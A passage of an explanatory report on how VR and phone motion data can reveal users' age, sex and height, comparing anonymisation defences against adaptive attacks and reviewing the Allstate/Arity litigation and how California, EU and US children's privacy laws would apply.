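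The researchers then built a defence called deep motion masking, in which a neural network alters the live stream. They compare it to a voice changer that disguises the speaker but keeps the words. Compared with earlier defences, they measured that it made users at least 20 times harder to link across sessions, and 182 study participants found the altered movements nearly three times as hard to tell from real ones. Simulations suggested that it hardly affected how players interact with virtual objects.

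These results are about identifying individuals and don't show whether the defences hide sex or age. A defence could make a tall man indistinguishable from other tall men and still reveal his sex and height. According to *Pantomime* (Hanisch, Todt and Strufe, 2026), deep motion masking also needs a large training dataset and works only for the application it was trained on.

### Giving the movement to another body

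Full-body tracking records a person's shoulder width and limb lengths. Motion retargeting removes these measurements by transferring the movement to a different skeleton. Carr, Xu and Lu (2024), in *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization*, use two encoders, networks that compress a recording into a short list of numbers. One is meant to capture the action and the other the person. A third network combines the action numbers from the user's recording with the person numbers from a dummy's recording. During training, a classifier is trained to recognise the user from the action numbers, and the action encoder is trained to prevent this.

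The paper lists age and gender among the attributes that retargeting should hide, but this classifier is trained to recognise individuals. The published version, *Privacy-centric Deep Motion Retargeting for Anonymization of Skeleton-Based Motion Visualization* (Carr, Xu and colleagues, 2025), also reports success at preventing identification. Retargeting should at least remove height and the shoulder-to-hip ratio. If body shape carries most of the information about sex, as Bobbert and colleagues found for human viewers, retargeting may hide sex well, but that still needs a direct test.

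Hanisch and colleagues designed Pantomime to account for how the parts of a moving body depend on each other. For example, a tall person bends the shoulder differently from a short one to pick up the same object. An attacker can therefore use an unaltered joint to reconstruct an altered one. Pantomime uses models trained on large collections of human movement. It converts each pose into a model's internal representation, adds noise there and converts the result back, which produces a slightly different but plausible movement. Adding more noise increases privacy but makes the movement less like the original. The researchers assumed an attacker who adapts to the defence, and reduced identification accuracy to 10%. They also asked people to judge how natural the movements looked. Their stated aim, too, is to prevent identification.

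Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) give the most direct comparison of oblivious and adaptive attacks in *MIRAGE*. MIRAGE adds a learned correction to each frame, based on the frames before it. The researchers tested it and several other methods on recordings of 40 people, where guessing would identify 2.5%. They also measured how well existing models, and models retrained on the altered data, could still recognise 49 actions. All figures are percentages.

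| Method | Identified: oblivious | Identified: adaptive | Actions: existing model | Actions: retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.4 | 75.4 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Frame-by-frame correction (Moon and colleagues) | 44.3 | 69.4 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| MIRAGE | 10.4 | 43.4 | 37.0 | 83.9 |
| Retargeting with adversarial training | 7.3 | 24.2 | 2.4 | 19.9 |
| Newer retargeting method | 22.1 | 12.2 | 75.8 | 55.4 |

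MIRAGE seems to work very well only against attackers who don't retrain. Retraining raises identification from 10% to 43%, and the strongest adaptive attack reached 49%. The action results help explain why. Existing software recognised only 37% of actions in the altered data, but retrained software recognised 84%. Most of the information about actions was therefore still there in an unfamiliar form, as was most of the information about identity.

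The newer retargeting method is an exception because retraining made the attack less accurate. An attacker could keep the old model and identify 22%. But retargeting needs a dummy skeleton and a complete recording, so it suits stored data better than a live game.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. Oblivious attacks on MIRAGE identified half of the 40 people in at most about 2% of their recordings, but one attack identified the most exposed person in 44% of theirs.

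Carr and colleagues did not include inference of sex and age in their tests. Moon and colleagues trained their original method to confuse both a gender classifier and an identity classifier. But in the comparison above, its protection against identification almost disappeared once the attacker retrained, and its protection of gender could be just as weak.

### Attacking through another sensor

An attacker can switch to an unprotected data stream, and some streams have few defences. Ibragimov and colleagues found 28 papers on protecting eye-movement data and 27 on head movement, but only seven on full-body movement and two on facial movement. In Jarin and colleagues' study of ten apps, facial expressions gave the highest average score for age. An app with face tracking would still have that information even if a defence perfectly hid the user's head and controller movements.

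MetaGuard covers neither eye tracking nor full-body tracking. If an app can read the proportions of the user's skeleton from a Quest headset, faking the headset's height achieves little unless the system also alters the skeleton to match. Hand tracking poses the same problem because it reveals the size of the user's hands. Developers can use feature rankings to decide where to add noise first, but an adaptive attacker will switch to the next most useful feature.

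### What an app can hide and still work

A multiplayer app can hide height from the server and other players with little downside by scaling the avatar with one fixed factor and adjusting every other data stream to match. Hiding height from the app itself is harder. MetaGuard runs as a plug-in inside the app, so a dishonest developer could read the data before the plug-in alters them. Nair and colleagues believe the same method would work in the headset's own software, which would also protect users from apps, but not from the device maker.

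Scaling is less suitable for public *Beat Saber* replays, because they are used to verify scores and a scaled swing may miss a block that the player hit.

The best evidence that a defence can hide gender comes from phones, where gender inference fell close to chance while an activity tracker kept nearly all its accuracy. In a headset, a defence would have to disguise height, arm span, hand size and voice together. Disguising these might be enough for a single session, since short recordings without height seem to reveal little about gender, but probably not for months of data.

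Defences have been tested less for age than for gender or height. MetaGuard's lower bound on height would hide the most obvious clue that a user is a child, since a child of 122 cm would appear to be at least 149.6 cm tall. But that change of about 28 cm is far larger than the few centimetres players are likely to adapt to. The child's movements would also keep their quick rhythm, which would look unusual in a larger body.

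In some apps, the useful information also reveals the attribute that a defence is meant to hide. Walking pace tends to fall with age, so a fitness app that reports pace accurately will always reveal something about its user's age.

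## What harm can follow, and what do the laws require?

Companies already collect motion data from millions of people, and some sell products based on it, but that does not mean they use it to estimate anyone's age, sex or height. The best-documented commercial case involves driving.

### Phone sensors and car insurance

In January 2025, Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity over data from the phones of more than 45 million Americans, according to The Record's *Texas sues Allstate, alleging it violated data privacy rights*. The state alleges that Arity paid app developers millions of dollars to include its software in apps such as Life360, which families use to share their locations, and GasBuddy, which helps drivers find cheap petrol. The software allegedly collected each phone's location and its accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer readings. Arity then sold insurers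 access to "driving behavior" data.

Two GasBuddy users filed a class action a month later. Their complaint, *Mahoney et al. v. Allstate et al* (2025), alleges that the software also recorded trips, inferred events such as speeding and distracted driving, and collected each phone's advertising identifier. According to the plaintiffs, the companies could not reliably link this data to particular drivers, so they bought names, phone numbers and addresses from the app developers.

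Neither the factual allegations in that complaint nor The Record's account of the Texas case mentions any inference of age, sex or height. A car insurer would gain little from such inferences, because applicants normally state their age. But a company that holds both motion data and customers' names could look up the customers' ages elsewhere and use the labelled recordings to train an attack model.

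The case does involve another kind of wrong inference, because the software allegedly could not tell whether a phone's owner was driving and so could record a bus or taxi passenger as a driver. The plaintiffs say they faced higher premiums or lost coverage as a result. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed some of their claims in *In re Allstate and Arity Consumer Privacy Litigation* and let others proceed. The surviving claims include wiretapping, credit reporting and consumer protection claims, according to the National Law Review (2026). The court had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so its decision does not establish what the companies did. Allstate says consumers share driving data only after clear notice and an explicit opt-in, according to KSL's *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking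 of drivers*.

### What headset companies are known to do

Companies also use headset data commercially, but none of the known examples involves inferring demographics from movement. Jarin and colleagues found that apps such as *Pavlov VR* and *Shuttle Commander* disclose that they use collected data for marketing, though *Shuttle Commander* limits this to its own marketing. Some of the navigation apps they inspected had no privacy disclosures, while others disclosed that they collect data for advertising and share it with other companies. According to Meta's advertising guide, advertisers can choose an audience by age and gender, but Meta can get both from account data.

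*Benefits and privacy in virtual reality commerce* (Hassanin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes pilot projects in which Hershey's and Kellogg tracked shoppers' gaze in virtual stores to improve product placement and shelf layout. These projects used eye movements rather than body motion.

No public evidence shows a company secretly inferring age, sex or height from headset or phone movement. Aerendir's phone-based check does infer age from motion, but that is its stated purpose. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a company can make these inferences on its own servers, where outsiders cannot see them.

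### How an inferred attribute could hurt someone

Jarin and colleagues built a taxonomy that links personal attributes to possible misuse. They started from the 12 categories of personal information in California's privacy law and added attributes from an advertising industry list, Meta's advertising guide, California's identity-theft law, and research on harassment and profiling in virtual reality. They tagged each attribute with every source or threat it relates to. Gender, for example, has tags for advertising and personal safety. Age has both, plus one for identity theft, because thieves can use a date of birth.

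The taxonomy helps identify possible misuses but does not measure how likely each one is. The researchers assume that an attribute's inference score applies to every threat the attribute is tagged with. So if a model infers gender with an F1 of 85%, they rate the user at high risk of both targeted advertising and harassment, although their experiment measured neither.

Advertising is the most plausible use, because errors cost advertisers little. In the earlier *Beat Saber* example, most of the players the model labelled as women were men, but an advertiser who wanted to reach women would still do better by targeting that group than by targeting players at random. Jarin and colleagues point out that an advertiser with its own inferences could also bypass the platform's advertising service. Users might then lose whatever control over targeting that service offers.

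Harassment could do much more damage to each person affected. Jarin and colleagues cite research in which marginalised users hid their gender, age or body measurements to avoid harm, for example through their choice of avatar. A woman who uses a male avatar for this reason still sends her motion stream to other players. But to infer her gender from it, a harasser would need a trained model or a tool built by someone else, and listening to her voice would often be easier. A harasser using a model as inaccurate as the one in the example would also pick out more men than women.

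Discrimination could be harder to notice if a company varied prices or offers by inferred sex, because it would not have to ask customers their sex. Insurers in the European Union have had to charge men and women the same premiums on new contracts since December 2012, following the Court of Justice's *Test-Achats* ruling. If an insurer used motion data to set prices, its model could still treat men and women differently by relying on height or gait, which correlate with sex, even if nobody had trained it to infer sex.

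A game that infers a player is probably a child could protect them by switching off chat with strangers, or exploit them by promoting purchases that children find hard to resist. Jarin and colleagues also cite research on "shockvertising", advertisements designed to frighten. In one imagined example, an advertiser infers that a user fears heights and then shows them falling from a virtual building. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the main headset studies did not test whether a model can tell children from adults.

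Wrong labels can cause harm in all these cases. If a game labels an adult as a child, that person may lose access to features. Someone who doesn't know about a label also cannot ask the company to correct it.

### What users know and expect

According to research cited by Jarin and colleagues, people often share sensor data without recognising the risk, because doing so feels routine. The escape-room players provide some direct evidence of this, since they could name at most three of the attributes the game had collected.

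In the Allstate case, even users who read all of Life360's notices could not have learned that sharing their motion data might raise the price of their insurance. According to the court, Life360 asked for access to location and motion sensors to support its features, and warned that it might share location data for research, advertising and analytics. The Record found that the app's privacy policy also mentioned sharing gyroscope and accelerometer data, but not Arity or the sale of data to insurers.

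Other apps gave users more information. The privacy policy of MyRadar, a weather app, names Arity, and its chief executive says sharing is always opt-in. The court declined to treat the notices as proof of consent at this stage, partly because the parties disagreed about which versions applied and whether each plaintiff had accepted them.

People may also consent to data collection without knowing what can be inferred from the data. A player who agrees to head tracking expects the view to move when they turn their head, but has no particular reason to expect the app to estimate their age.

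### The industry's case

Supporters of the industry argue that headsets cannot work without this data. *Balancing User Privacy and Innovation in Augmented and Virtual Reality* (2021), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, explains that a headset must track head and arm movements continuously to reproduce them in a virtual world. It warns that treating all headset data alike would regulate some kinds too much and others too little.

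They also point out that users already provide details such as age and gender to personalise their experience. This argument has become stronger for age. Cobler and Nguyen (2026), in *Supreme Court Lets Texas' Age App Verification Law Stand*, report that Texas can continue to enforce a law that requires app stores such as Apple's and Google's to verify the ages of all users and pass an age category to developers. A developer with reliable account data has little reason to estimate age from head movement.

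Both arguments are valid but limited. A game needs head position to draw the scene, but that need doesn't justify using the data to estimate the player's gender. Account data contains only what users have chosen or been required to disclose, so inference adds the most information about people who have withheld an attribute or given a false one, some of whom have good reasons. ITIF itself recommends requiring transparency and choice for personal information inferred from biometric data.

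### One game and four definitions

To see how the law applies, suppose a studio sells a VR rhythm game in California and the EU. The game sends each player's head movements and account number to the studio's server, where a model labels the player "male" or "female" and estimates their age. The studio uses the results to choose advertisements, but never tries to work out who anyone is.

Whether the strictest rules apply often depends on whether head movement counts as biometric data, and the main laws define this differently.

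| Law | Test for biometric data | Does the game's motion stream qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | The business uses the data, or intends to, to establish identity | Probably not |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The processed data allow or confirm unique identification | Possibly, but not as sensitive data |
| EU AI Act | The data result from technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics | Probably |
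| US children's privacy rule | The identifier can be used to recognise an individual automatically | Possibly |

### California

California's law covers companies that do business in the state and exceed certain thresholds, such as buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households a year. Its definition of personal information is broad enough to include a motion stream linked to an account, and it lists inferences used to build a profile of a consumer's characteristics as personal information too. In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that consumers have a right to see such inferences even if the company generated them itself.

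The studio must therefore tell players what it collects and why, and players can ask to see, correct or delete their labels. They can also stop the studio from selling the labels or sharing them for advertising based on players' activity across services. But the studio generally does not need players' consent before it infers the labels.

Jarin and colleagues argue that abstracted sensor data fits California's definition of biometric information, and warn that companies might interpret the definition more narrowly to avoid its protections. The definition includes behavioural characteristics and gives gait patterns as an example, so the lack of a camera image matters less than the purpose for which a business uses the data. The original law covered characteristics that *can* be used to establish identity, but since January 2023 it has covered only those that a business uses or intends to use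 for this purpose. The studio in the example could identify its players from their movement, but it only profiles them, so its data probably falls outside the definition.

Biometric information counts as sensitive only when a business processes it to uniquely identify a consumer. Ethnic origin and health are on the list of sensitive information, but sex and age are not. A model that inferred ethnicity from the same recordings, as Jarin and colleagues tried to do, would therefore fall under stricter rules than one that inferred gender.

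Children have more protection. A business may not sell or share the personal information of someone it knows to be under 16 without opt-in consent, which must come from a parent if the child is under 13. A business that wilfully disregards a consumer's age counts as knowing it. A studio whose own model labels a player as 14 might find it hard to claim it did not know the player was under 16, although the label could be wrong.

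State regulations in force since January 2026 come closer to regulating the attack model. They require a risk assessment when a business uses personal information to train technology that profiles people from automated measurements of their bodies. Such technology probably includes a model that infers gender from head height, even if it doesn't identify anyone.

### The GDPR

Under the GDPR, a motion stream linked to a player's account is personal data, and estimating the player's gender and age from it needs a legal basis. Performance of a contract is unlikely to be enough, because a company can provide a rhythm game without knowing its players' gender. *Mousse* (2025) concerned a French railway company that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought tickets. The EU Court of Justice held that personalising messages by gender was not essential to a contract for rail travel.

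The studio would probably need players' consent and could not rely on a legitimate interest in advertising. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to personalise advertising with their data without their consent. The studio would also have to tell players specifically about the profiling. Players can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time, and the studio must then stop.

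The GDPR bans processing certain sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These include data about health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. They include biometric data only when a company processes them to uniquely identify someone, which the studio does not do.

The court has interpreted this list to include information that companies or authorities can deduce. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules applied. In the 2023 Meta case, it added that the rules apply whether or not the revealed information is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it extended the reasoning to customers' medicine orders from an online pharmacy.

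These rulings do not turn sex or age into sensitive data, but they matter if the studio infers something on the list. Using a model to look for anxiety or a movement disorder in the same recordings would count as processing health data, even if the model was often wrong. If a model labels a transgender woman "male" and her account lists her as "female", the mismatch could suggest that she is transgender, but the court has not settled whether such a mismatch counts as sensitive data.

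A player can demand the correction of a wrong label. In *Deldits* (2025), the court held that a Hungarian authority had to correct inaccurate data about a refugee's gender identity and could not require proof of surgery. Like California's right to see inferences, this right helps only players who know or suspect that the label exists.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates biometric categorisation, which means using an AI system to assign people to categories based on their biometric data. Its introductory text gives sex and age as examples of such categories. The Act's definition of biometric data seems to cover head movement, because it omits the GDPR's requirement that the data allow unique identification. This is uncertain, because the introductory text also says that "biometric data" should be interpreted in light of the GDPR.

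The Act exempts categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The studio would struggle to rely on this exemption, because the game runs just as well without advertisements targeted by gender.

Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited biometric categorisation that infers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include sex or age, so the studio may infer them. But since August 2026, anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system has had to inform the people exposed to it. If head movement counts as biometric data, the studio must tell players that the system is operating.

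It is less clear whether the system is also "high-risk", which would bring duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected" attributes. Sex and age are protected under EU anti-discrimination law, which suggests that the list covers them. But the Act's introductory text describes this entry as covering the GDPR's sensitive attributes, which do not include sex or age. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

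### Children in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its children's privacy rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule applies to online services directed at children under 13 and to services whose operators actually know they are collecting a child's data. These operators need a parent's verifiable consent before they collect a child's personal information.

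The amended definition of personal information includes biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise an individual, such as "gait patterns". Unlike in California, data can qualify even if the company neither uses it for recognition nor intends to. Models have identified headset users in large groups with over 90% accuracy, so there is a good argument that a detailed recording of head and hand movement qualifies. But the rule does not mention such movement, and nobody seems to have tested the argument in court.

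Measurements calculated from raw sensor data could still fall outside the FTC's rule. The 2024 draft would have covered "data derived from" voice, gait or facial data, but the final rule dropped that phrase. A company whose app kept only a child's average head height and step rate might argue that nobody could recognise the child from these numbers, although they could help a model estimate age. The FTC also decided not to add inferred data as a separate category. An inferred gender may still be covered if the company stores it with an identifier, such as an account number that it uses to recognise the user over time.

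If the game is directed at children, the studio needs parental consent to collect their data. It needs separate consent to disclose the data to third parties for advertising, and it may not keep the data indefinitely. If the game is for a general audience, the studio's duties depend on what it knows about players' ages. A model's estimate that a player is probably 11 may not amount to actual knowledge, but an age category from an app store is much stronger evidence of it.

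### What Jarin and colleagues recommend

Jarin and colleagues want regulators to examine how headset companies define sensor data in their privacy policies, so that data does not lose legal protection because of a label such as "abstracted". They recommend that apps collect only the data they need to function, that users opt in to each sensor group separately, and that platforms offer ways to obscure sensitive features. They would also like headsets to be covered by protections similar to those California gives to people under 16 and to sensitive information. For users, they propose a dashboard that shows which attributes each app could reveal, and an AI assistant that suggests or changes privacy settings.

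These measures would help most with sensors that an app can work without. A flight simulator does not need facial expressions, so a rule against unnecessary collection would bar it from recording them. Immersive apps need head position to work, so these measures cannot prevent an app from inferring a standing player's height.

Limiting how companies use motion data could be more effective. Lawmakers could require separate consent before a company infers sex or age from movement, whether or not it also identifies anyone. This would close the gap in California's definition without interfering with how headsets work. But it would be hard to enforce, because regulators would have to inspect a company's models and records to find out whether it was making these inferences.
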